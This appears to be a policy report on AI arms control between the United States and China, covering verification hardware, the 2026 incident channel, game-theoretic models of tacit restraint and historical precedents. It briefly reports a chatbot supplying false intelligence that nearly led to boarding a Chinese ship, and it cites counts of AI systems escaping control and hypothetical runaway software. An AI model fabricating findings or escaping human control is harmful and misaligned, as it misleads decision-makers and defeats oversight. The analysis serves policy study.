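Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the information that proves compliance should be technically separate from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. He also wants joint teams to test possible ways of cheating before negotiating positions become fixed, so that opponents find it harder to invent technical objections later.

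Nuclear weapons specialists have worked on a similar problem for decades. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that measured a container's radiation behind an "information barrier" and showed only a green or red light. The inspected state had to be sure that the device leaked no other information, and the inspectors had to be sure that the light was accurate. The three never used the system.

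In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method for checking that a warhead is genuine without ever recording its secret design. The inspected state loads the detectors in advance with the inverse of the pattern that a real warhead should produce. If the warhead is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading, which reveals nothing about the design. The idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

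Similar methods for AI are less mature. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he says it does not show that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose placing a small security processor next to the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done. A rival might then learn, without seeing the model or the code, that no training run had passed a given threshold.

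Each side would then have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each supply a processor, with the device locking itself if the two processors' results differ. The enclosure is harder to trust, because engineers can't prove physical defences correct as they can some software.

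They also propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of n tampered devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 devices, about 10% for 100 and 0.1% for one. Sampling would therefore be better at catching a large secret training run, which would need many tampered devices, than at stopping someone from smuggling out a powerful model, which by their account might need only one.

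Filtering looks most promising for a narrow yes-or-no question about something both sides can identify, such as whether a known data centre exceeded a limit. It can't stop an intelligence agency from combining the answer with satellite images, job advertisements and intercepted messages.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing have so far attempted only the least intrusive exchanges. Their officials first met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks then lapsed. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Negotiators took up the subject during trade talks in New York on 20 September, and Xi then made a state visit to Washington.

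The two governments published separate texts after that visit. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), is nearly identical but uses the term "AI". It adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

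The governments disagree more about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A month later Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The two sides can exchange information without settling this disagreement if the exchange doesn't require them to accept limits.

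### The Chinese cargo ship

Shortly before the September talks, a CNN story showed why such a channel might matter. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an American intelligence report that had circulated that spring, during the war with Iran. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military prepared to intercept and board it.

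Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo, and that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. The story rests on four anonymous sources. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), adds that the Pentagon declined to comment and that China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

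Huxiu suggests that the incident led to the channel, since CNN published its story on 18 September and the negotiators met two days later. Neither government has linked the two. The leaders had already agreed in May to a dialogue, so the publicity could at most have sped up the channel.

An AI incident channel would also probably not have helped. Until the Americans found the mistake, they thought they had intelligence about a dangerous cargo, not an AI incident, and calling Beijing to check would have revealed the operation. They needed a second analyst to read the report, which is how they caught the error, according to Huxiu. If troops had boarded the ship, the two sides would have needed an ordinary military crisis line. The planned memorandum between the militaries may therefore matter more in such cases than the AI channel.

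The channel would be more useful when a government knows that its own AI system has gone wrong and that the effects may reach the other country. A warning that runaway software is attacking Chinese power stations, and that nobody in Washington ordered the attack, could prevent retaliation.

### What the two governments have not defined

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover the direct alert channel and methods of testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the arrangement includes no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent gave no start date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A week later, on the eve of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, public statements still did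 not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, also according to EconoTimes. After the meeting, US officials reported an understanding on human control of military decisions, but it leaves those questions open.

So the two countries have settled that they will talk and that a channel should exist. Older notification agreements are much more specific:

| | Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | US-Soviet missile launch agreement, 1988 | US-China AI channel, 2026 |
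|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Radioactive release that could harm another state | Any launch of a long-range land- or submarine-based ballistic missile | "AI incidents", with no public definition |
| Deadline | Immediately | At least 24 hours before launch | None published |
| Operators | National contact points | Permanent centres in Washington and Moscow | Not named |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident | Planned date, launch area and impact area | Not published |

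The trigger for an alert is probably the hardest part to agree on. Huxiu cites a British count of 1,664 cases of AI systems escaping control in 2026 up to 9 August, including 306 in July. At July's rate, a channel that covered every case would carry about ten alerts a day, and its operators would soon stop paying attention. Before the summit, the United States proposed covering only incidents that threaten national security, which leaves open who decides what counts as a threat. Huxiu argues that Beijing fears a threshold that Washington defines alone.

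If each government decides for itself which incidents to report, it can stay silent about its most embarrassing failures. Prompt and detailed alerts are more useful, but they also reveal which systems a country runs and how they fail. An agreed list of incidents that call for an alert would help. It could include an AI system attacking another country's infrastructure, or the theft of a model that can help design biological weapons. The parties could also agree that an alert is not an admission of fault.

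China has accepted precise duties of this kind before. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches. In September 2024, China gave the United States some notice before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific.

### Would anyone answer?

Earlier US-China lines of communication worked poorly in crises. The two presidents had a hotline from 1998, but after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington said was a mistake, Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for a week. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in April 2001, Chinese officials did not answer the US embassy's calls for hours.

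The US and Chinese defence ministries agreed on their own telephone link in 2008. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had on occasion rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, its defence secretary asked for a call and China refused. China resumed the military talks only after a summit in November 2023.

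But Chinese commanders have taken some important calls. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Staff had arranged those calls in advance.

When crisis calls failed, China either blamed the United States or was showing its displeasure. Chinese officers rarely have authority to discuss a crisis before the leadership has decided on its position. Many in Beijing also suspect that crisis lines mainly make American patrols near China's coast safer, and so more frequent. Judging by this record, Beijing would probably answer a call warning of runaway software that threatened both countries, but would be much less likely to answer after an American AI error had killed Chinese sailors, at least in the first hours.

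Relations between the US and Chinese militaries have improved somewhat. In May 2026, Pete Hegseth joined Trump's trip to China, becoming the first US defence secretary to accompany a president there. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* reports that the Chinese account of the leaders' meeting also called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. But Hegseth apparently held no separate meeting with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing has broken off military contacts before.

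The design of the channel could reduce its dependence on political goodwill. A telephone call between senior officials fails if one of them declines to talk, but a written alert to a permanently staffed office arrives even if the leadership doesn't want to talk. The American and Soviet centres exchanged launch notices this way. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline have long sent each other test messages around the clock, often passages from literature. A similar routine between Washington and Beijing would cost almost nothing and would quickly show whether the other end was staffed.

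## How rivals can hold back without a treaty

Informal restraint limits what states build, which exchanging information alone does not. Each state holds back because it expects its rival to do the same, though neither is legally obliged to. A power that refuses treaties can take part because it doesn't have to sign one.

American strategists developed the idea around 1960. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* counted unilateral steps and tacit arrangements as arms control, alongside negotiated ones. They thought enemies could have "a mutual interest in inducing and reciprocating arms restraint".

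### Pauses, tacit bargains and promises

A unilateral pause does not require the rival to do anything. A government that stops a project because it is unsafe or too expensive would stop even if its rival sped up. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* calls unilateral arms control an oxymoron, but accepts that a state may move first to prompt a response.

In a tacit bargain, each side's restraint depends on the other's, and the two communicate mainly through their actions. *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1987) gives the example of a state at war that avoids bombing non-military targets in the hope that its opponent will do the same.

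Downs and Rocke also cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, which shows how a government might open a tacit bargain. The United States would temporarily take half its nuclear forces out of action, partly by sending half its submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth on half its Minuteman silos. If the Soviet Union followed within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent. Garwin's plan included a spoken invitation, so it was not purely tacit, but Downs and Rocke say few bargains are.

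A stated political commitment, such as the Seoul summit text on military AI, may not change anyone's conduct, but a tacit bargain can exist even while both governments deny it. For example, in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (2005) expected both superpowers to avoid nuclear weapons in some limited wars, although both often officially dismissed the idea.

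Confusing these arrangements can be dangerous. If the United States paused work for safety reasons, and Beijing mistook the pause for an offer and held back in return, Beijing would feel cheated when the United States solved the safety problem and resumed work.

### Why governments choose informal deals

In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that states choose informal agreements because they are less visible, need no ratification, take less time, and are easier to change or abandon. The SALT II treaty took seven years to negotiate, and the US Senate never approved it. An AI treaty that took as long would probably be out of date before it entered into force.

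The same features make informal deals fragile. States stake their reputation on a promise when they sign a treaty, so they have less to lose by breaking an informal deal. Informal terms also tend to be vague. Lipson gives the example of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, which cooperate but also spy on each other. The United States and Israel have signed secret accords since 1951, yet it is still sometimes hard to tell a serious violation from "normal cheating". The United States and China would have more trouble agreeing on the difference.

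Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that legal form matters much. They think states comply mainly because they fear that a rival will respond to a violation with one of its own. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But Morrow also found that treaties often helped states agree on what to refrain from. The theory of informal deals proposed by Lipson, Downs and Rocke has less evidence behind it, and Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of it.

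### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Many scholars model an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma that the rivals play again and again, as Fearon notes in a paper on arming. In each period a state receives one of these payoffs:

- T if it cheats while its rival holds back
- R if both hold back
- P if both race
- something worse than P if it holds back while its rival cheats

Each rival gains most by racing while the other holds back, but both do better if both hold back than if both race. If they face this choice only once, both race, but if they face it repeatedly, a state that races now can lose its rival's restraint later.

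Suppose each side holds back until the other cheats, then races forever. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state places on the next period compared with the current one.

1. Mutual restraint is worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − d).
2. Cheating is worth T now and P in every later period, or T + dP / (1 − d).
3. Restraint is at least as good as cheating when d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

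With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, d must be at least 0.5, which means a government must care at least half as much about the next period as about this one.

A period is the time a state needs to notice its rival's move and answer it. If a state can respond within a week, say Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, the right model is a game a week. A cheater who escapes notice for k periods collects T in each of them, so dᵏ has to meet the same threshold:

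| Gain from cheating (T) | Lowest d if the rival notices after one period | Lowest d if it notices after three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

For example, suppose a government values a payoff next year at 0.8 of the same payoff this year. If T is 5, restraint can last when detection takes three years, but not when it takes four. If T is 9, even a two-year delay is too long.

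The model assumes two unified governments that know the payoffs, which never change. It also assumes that cheating always comes to light eventually and that neither government knows which period will be the last. If they knew, each would cheat in that period, since no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the period before it, and so on back to the start. Even when d is high enough, restraint is possible but not guaranteed, because two rivals who both expect a race will keep racing.

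Permanent punishment is harsh when states make mistakes. If a false alarm sets off the race with probability e in each period, d × (1 − e) has to meet the threshold. A 20% chance raises the lowest workable d from 0.5 to 0.625. A milder punishment would do less damage after a false alarm but would also deter less.

### Drawing a line that a rival can recognise

Limits that nobody negotiates have to be obvious. Schelling argued that they must rest on differences of kind rather than degree. Two enemies can settle on using no nuclear weapons much more easily than on using only small ones. Sometimes an arbitrary but conspicuous feature, such as a parallel of latitude, can serve as the limit.

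A limit on training compute is a poor candidate for a tacit bargain, because no obvious line separates a permitted training run from one twice as large. A round number might serve as the line, much as a parallel of latitude can serve as a border. But both sides would have to count compute the same way, and better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit.

The line between autonomous weapons and other weapons is clearer in principle, but it depends on software, which a state can update as soon as inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest limiting something visible instead, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whatever their software. That rule would be simple, but armies now depend on such drones, so a state could gain a lot by cheating.

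A government either keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches or it doesn't, and no rival can check which. Rivals may not need to check. If a government mainly fears its own machines' errors, T is no larger than R, so the threshold falls to zero and the government holds back even when nobody is watching. AI that advises commanders is a harder case because reliance on advice is a matter of degree, outsiders can't see it, and faster decisions may win battles.

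Schelling also noticed that the tacit understandings between Washington and Moscow mostly concerned what each side did with its weapons, and rarely which weapons it owned. The same may hold for AI. Two governments could more easily refrain from using AI to attack each other's nuclear command networks than from developing the software to do it.

### Misread signals

In their 1985 article, Downs and colleagues list four sources of uncertainty in arms races: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control. All four would apply to AI. If activity at China's largest data centres fell, the cause might be restraint, a shortage of chips or a move to a hidden site.

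Control may be the worst of these problems for model training, because companies do most of it. Beijing could mistake an American company's new training run for a decision by Washington. Accidents have ended restraint before. Lamberth and Scharre describe how German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, after which both sides stopped sparing each other's cities.

Downs and Rocke simulated arms races in which states misread their rivals' moves in a biased way. They report that a larger bias than the one they used would make tacit bargaining almost impossible, and that a smaller one would be "historically naive". Under one strategy in the simulation, cautious reciprocity, a state answers a cooperative gesture with a smaller one. This protects the state from exploitation, but a rival that is already suspicious may see the smaller gesture as a refusal.

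Schelling's remedy was for governments to explain more than they would in a formal negotiation, where the text at least records what each side expects. A government has to make clear what it is doing, why, and what it would accept in return. If the United States paused AI training as an offer to China, it would have to specify which runs had stopped, for how long, and what it wanted China to stop.

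### A lead that ends the game

The threat of a future race deters cheating only if the balance of power stays roughly as it is now. If the first state to build superintelligence gained a lasting and decisive lead, its rival could no longer punish it for cheating.

With the earlier payoffs and d at 0.9, mutual restraint is worth 3 / 0.1, or 30, while cheating that leads only to a race is worth 5 + 9, or 14. If cheating might instead win a permanent lead worth 100, a state does better by cheating when its chance of success is above about 19%, even if its rival notices immediately and races forever after a failed attempt.

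The prospect of a decisive lead weakens restraint even while neither side is cheating. If each period brings a 50% chance that a breakthrough will settle the contest, a state that would otherwise give the next period 0.9 times the weight of the current one should give it only 0.45, below the 0.5 needed to sustain restraint. Each side also has to worry that the other is making the same calculation.

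It is far from clear that AI could provide a decisive lead over a nuclear-armed state, which could still retaliate. But a rival that believes such a lead is possible may race, or attack the leading state's AI projects before they succeed.

### Making restraint believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could lower the risk of such an attack. Under the restraint they describe, the United States would still build powerful AI but would convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. This policy is unilateral, but it faces the same credibility problem as a bargain.

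Promises cost nothing to make, so a state with hostile plans would make them too. A costly signal is an action whose price helps to show or shape what a state will do. Patell and Guest distinguish four types by when the state pays:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Reputation staked on a public pledge |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI models respect the pledge |
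| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the cost by keeping its promise | AI chips held by a third party |

Sunk and instalment costs do little to reassure a rival that fears a decisive lead. An aggressive state would readily accept them, since it gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. In Patell and Guest's basic model, a promise backed by tied hands deters an aggressive state only if the loss from breaking it is at least as great as the value of dominance. If dominance is worth 100 and the state would lose 30 from a ruined reputation, it will break its word.

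This gets harder over time. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. Leaders also change, and a leader who is moderate now may become less so once domination is within reach.

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest propose could start soon. The government could ensure that the documents setting out how American AI models should behave include respect for other countries' sovereignty. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint and give more members of Congress access to information about secret weapons programmes that derive from AI. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike.

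New consultation rules would need careful wording. A 2014 bill required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no troops and be over in an hour, so that definition might not cover it. New rules could also backfire by convincing rivals that AI-derived weapons were close.

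Patell and Guest think none of these steps would be enough alone, though several together might be. Their more speculative ideas include escrow, in which the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But a sufficiently dominant United States might take them back, and Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

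Escrow could also support mutual restraint. If a cheater forfeits chips worth 4, the gain from cheating falls from 9 to 5, and the lowest d that sustains restraint drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

### When restraint suits both sides

A rival may doubt that a decisive lead in AI is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would abuse it. The case for pessimism depends on governments being sure that they will win such a lead or lose to a country that has one. Suppose the rival gives the first step a 60% chance, and each later step a 60% chance if the earlier ones happen. It then sees a 21.6% chance of disaster. If it rates the harm from that disaster at 100 and the harm from a preventive war at 20, it attacks. If a signal of US restraint lowers only the last estimate, from 60% to 50%, the overall chance falls to 18% and the rival waits. Even weak signals can therefore matter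 when a government is close to its threshold for attacking.

Fear of losing control of AI could help more, because it reduces the value of winning. Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will, so verification could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 9.5 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 67%, even though mutual restraint is still the best outcome.

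Fear of an accident also does little to restrain a government that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America stops, an outcome it considers just as bad. It therefore builds. It would stop if new evidence brought its estimate for China below 10%, or if it came to put its own risk of losing control above 20%. For both countries to hold back, China would have to reach a similar conclusion, and each government would need some reason to believe that the other had.

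## What informal restraint between rivals has achieved

Since 1958 the United States has tried informal restraint with the Soviet Union, Russia and China over nuclear tests, short-range nuclear weapons, commercial hacking, anti-satellite missiles and long-range warheads. Some attempts failed within months, while others have lasted decades. The differences help in judging what Washington and Beijing have recently said about military AI.

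### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. The pause would start on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November and then stopped. The American promise expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did. The pause lasted another twenty months, although the United States had promised little more than to give notice before testing.

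Each side could detect explosions in the air by their radioactive dust and shock waves, but small underground tests were harder to detect. The Los Alamos laboratory took advantage of this from January 1960, secretly carrying out about three dozen experiments with nuclear yields of less than a pound of TNT. American officials did not count these experiments as tests.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had set off 116 nuclear explosions in 1958. No country tested in 1959, and only France did in 1960, three times. The pause ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series that included the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had prepared the series in secret and announced it only days before. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume testing in the atmosphere. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests,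 more than in any other year.

The pause had lasted two years and ten months, partly because the three countries gave up little at first. All three had just finished large series of tests, and their laboratories had plenty of results to study. By 1961 Soviet designers had new warheads to try, and the two superpowers were in a crisis over Berlin. Moscow also cited tests by France, which had never joined the pause.

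A later pause has held much longer. According to Moskva 24's *МИД заявил, что Россия продолжает соблюдать добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026), Russia said in September that it still observes the voluntary moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990. The United States stopped testing in 1992. By then the two countries had together carried out more than 1,700 tests, and computer simulation was starting to provide some of what they would have learned from new ones. Both countries also signed the 1996 test-ban treaty, so the pause is not purely informal, though the treaty has never entered into force.

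### Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, about 2,150 in all. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use in battle, off its ships. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two presidents had signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

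Neither side accepted inspections, and other governments did not know how many tactical warheads the Soviet Union had at the start. Western estimates for 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000.

The United States said it had finished its withdrawals by July 1992. The Soviet tactical warheads once in Ukraine, Belarus and other republics were back in Russia by May of that year. Recent estimates of Russia's tactical stockpile range from about 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, so the reduction is very large on any estimate.

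Most of this restraint has lasted for 35 years, but American officials have long accused Russia of keeping warheads for its ground forces that it had promised to eliminate. Putin said in 2023 that Russia had moved tactical warheads into Belarus. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines, which would end part of its own restraint in the 2030s.

Both governments had strong reasons to act alone. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and Moscow wanted the warheads out of republics that were about to become independent. The American army had little use for nuclear shells that would now land in a united Germany or a friendly Poland. The exchange of announcements probably made the cuts faster and larger, but the cuts faced little resistance anyway.

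### Commercial hacking, 2015

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The understanding did not cover spying for national security.

That exception made the understanding hard to check. The victims of a break-in, or the security companies they hire, may find it only months later, and then have to work out who was responsible and why. An intruder who copies a jet engine design may be working for an air force, which the understanding allowed, or for a manufacturer, which it didn't.

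The best-known figures come from the American security company FireEye. Break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, so the whole drop cannot be credited to it.

The decline in Chinese intrusions may also have had other causes. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and before Xi's visit it was openly preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption in them, which may have stopped officers from stealing secrets for private profit. Some of the decline may not have been real, because FireEye could count only the intrusions that somebody found, and the hackers became more skilful as hacking moved from the military to China's civilian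 intelligence service.

The effect wore off within about three years. In November 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official said China was well outside the bounds of the understanding. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by annoying Washington.

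The understanding and the threat of sanctions that produced it probably reduced commercial hacking for a while. How much the understanding added to the effect of the threat is unknown.

### Anti-satellite tests from 2022

A missile that destroys a satellite leaves debris that endangers other satellites at similar heights, including those of the country that fired it. A Russian test in November 2021 created more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out such tests and asked other countries to make the same promise.

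About three dozen states have pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Russia and China have not, and both voted against a General Assembly resolution in December 2022 that called for such pledges. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9.

A breach would be very easy to spot, because radars and telescopes in many countries, some of them privately owned, track debris in orbit and would detect a destroyed satellite within hours. Of all the cases here, this one comes closest to meeting the conditions for restraint between rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

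No country carried out a destructive anti-satellite test in the three years after the American promise, including the two powers that had refused to join. This is weak evidence that the promise influenced outsiders, because tests were already rare. China, the United States, India and Russia carried out one each between 2007 and 2021. At that rate, about one every four years, any three-year period has roughly a 45% chance of passing without a test.

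The promise also required little of Washington. The US Navy had shown in 2008 that one of its missile-defence interceptors could destroy a satellite, so it had little need to demonstrate this again. The pledge does not stop anyone from building such missiles, firing them past a satellite or jamming its signals. Lamberth and Scharre list an earlier, broader case, in which Washington and Moscow tacitly limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

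### Warhead limits after New START

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state media report.

Washington did not take up the offer. President Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so China has little reason to accept a common limit. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports the Russian view that the United States chose an arms race by refusing to observe the limits voluntarily.

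The United States and Russia may have had a limited, informal deal after New START expired. In a podcast two days after the expiry, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), two American analysts mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. Neither government published terms. The six months ended in August, when Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

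Satellites can still count silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't show how many warheads sit on each missile. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's bases in 2020, and Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023. Neither country could now prove that it was keeping to the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington was not yet talking about adding warheads, though it had confirmed that it was ready to do so quickly and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. He had good reason to make the United States look bad, so his admission is some evidence that no increase was being discussed. But it does not show restraint, because loading extra warheads onto a whole force of land-based missiles takes years, and a government that had decided to do it in February might have added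 few by December.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They set no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Sixteen days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said "I don't think that will be useful". Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) reported this as doubt about returning to the old agreements, while Govorit Moskva's *Лавров усомнился в пользе двусторонних переговоров РФ и США по ядерной тематике* reported it as doubt about renewed talks with Washington on nuclear issues. He also wanted to take account of France, which has offered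 other European states the protection of its nuclear weapons.

Two states kept a limit for years, but it stopped suiting either of them once they began to worry about another state's weapons. The same could easily happen to a US-China bargain on AI if a third country caught up.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They did not sign a joint document, but both governments included the commitment in their published accounts of the meeting.

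This promise was new for China, which had not joined the United States, Britain and France when they made a similar one in 2022. For Washington, it restated existing policy. Neither side gave up much by making the statement, but it still has some value because an official in either country who wants to automate the launch decision would now have to explain why the president's statement no longer applies.

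No one outside the two governments can say whether the statement has changed anything. Neither country is known to have planned to let a machine decide on nuclear use, so continued human control is not evidence that the statement worked. A year later the United States voted against the General Assembly's resolution on the same subject, apparently because it objected to the Assembly setting the rule.

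### The Shenzhen understanding

The account of a broader agreement two years later comes from one American official, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his words at some length, and his description of the agreement changes. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that both sides agree that no major military operation should start without a human being involved.

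The Chinese account contains much less. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The article does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed.

| | Bessent, 20 November | Xinhua, 19 November |
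|---|---|---|
| Who holds the view | Trump and Xi | Xi |
| What it applies to | Military decisions, or major military actions | AI in general |
| What it requires | A human is involved | AI remains under human control |
| Status | An agreement | A proposal for cooperation |

Xi's phrase appears in the headline of *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), an article on his visit to Washington two months earlier, so it was not a concession won in Shenzhen either.

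Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reports. On the same day he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Neither government has released a text containing the agreement Bessent described, and the three-way declaration from Shenzhen does not mention AI. After the September visit, both governments published texts announcing their AI dialogue and incident channel, the Chinese one through Xinhua. Two months later they published nothing about this supposedly major achievement, most likely because the presidents discussed it in general terms and never settled the wording.

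Bessent may still have reported the conversation accurately. Leaders reach oral understandings, and Beijing may have seen no benefit in publicizing a limit on its own forces. But American diplomats in Geneva spent that week weakening the mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which fits the American preference for voluntary rules but also suggests that the White House did not expect the understanding to constrain much.

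### What would count as a breach

More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Asking which statement would forbid some plausible conduct is one way to see what the understanding might require.

| Conduct | 2024 statement | Bessent: "any military decisions" | Bessent: "major military actions" |
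|---|---|---|---|
| A computer launches nuclear missiles without a human order | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A president orders a launch within minutes because AI wrongly reports an attack | No breach | No breach | No breach |
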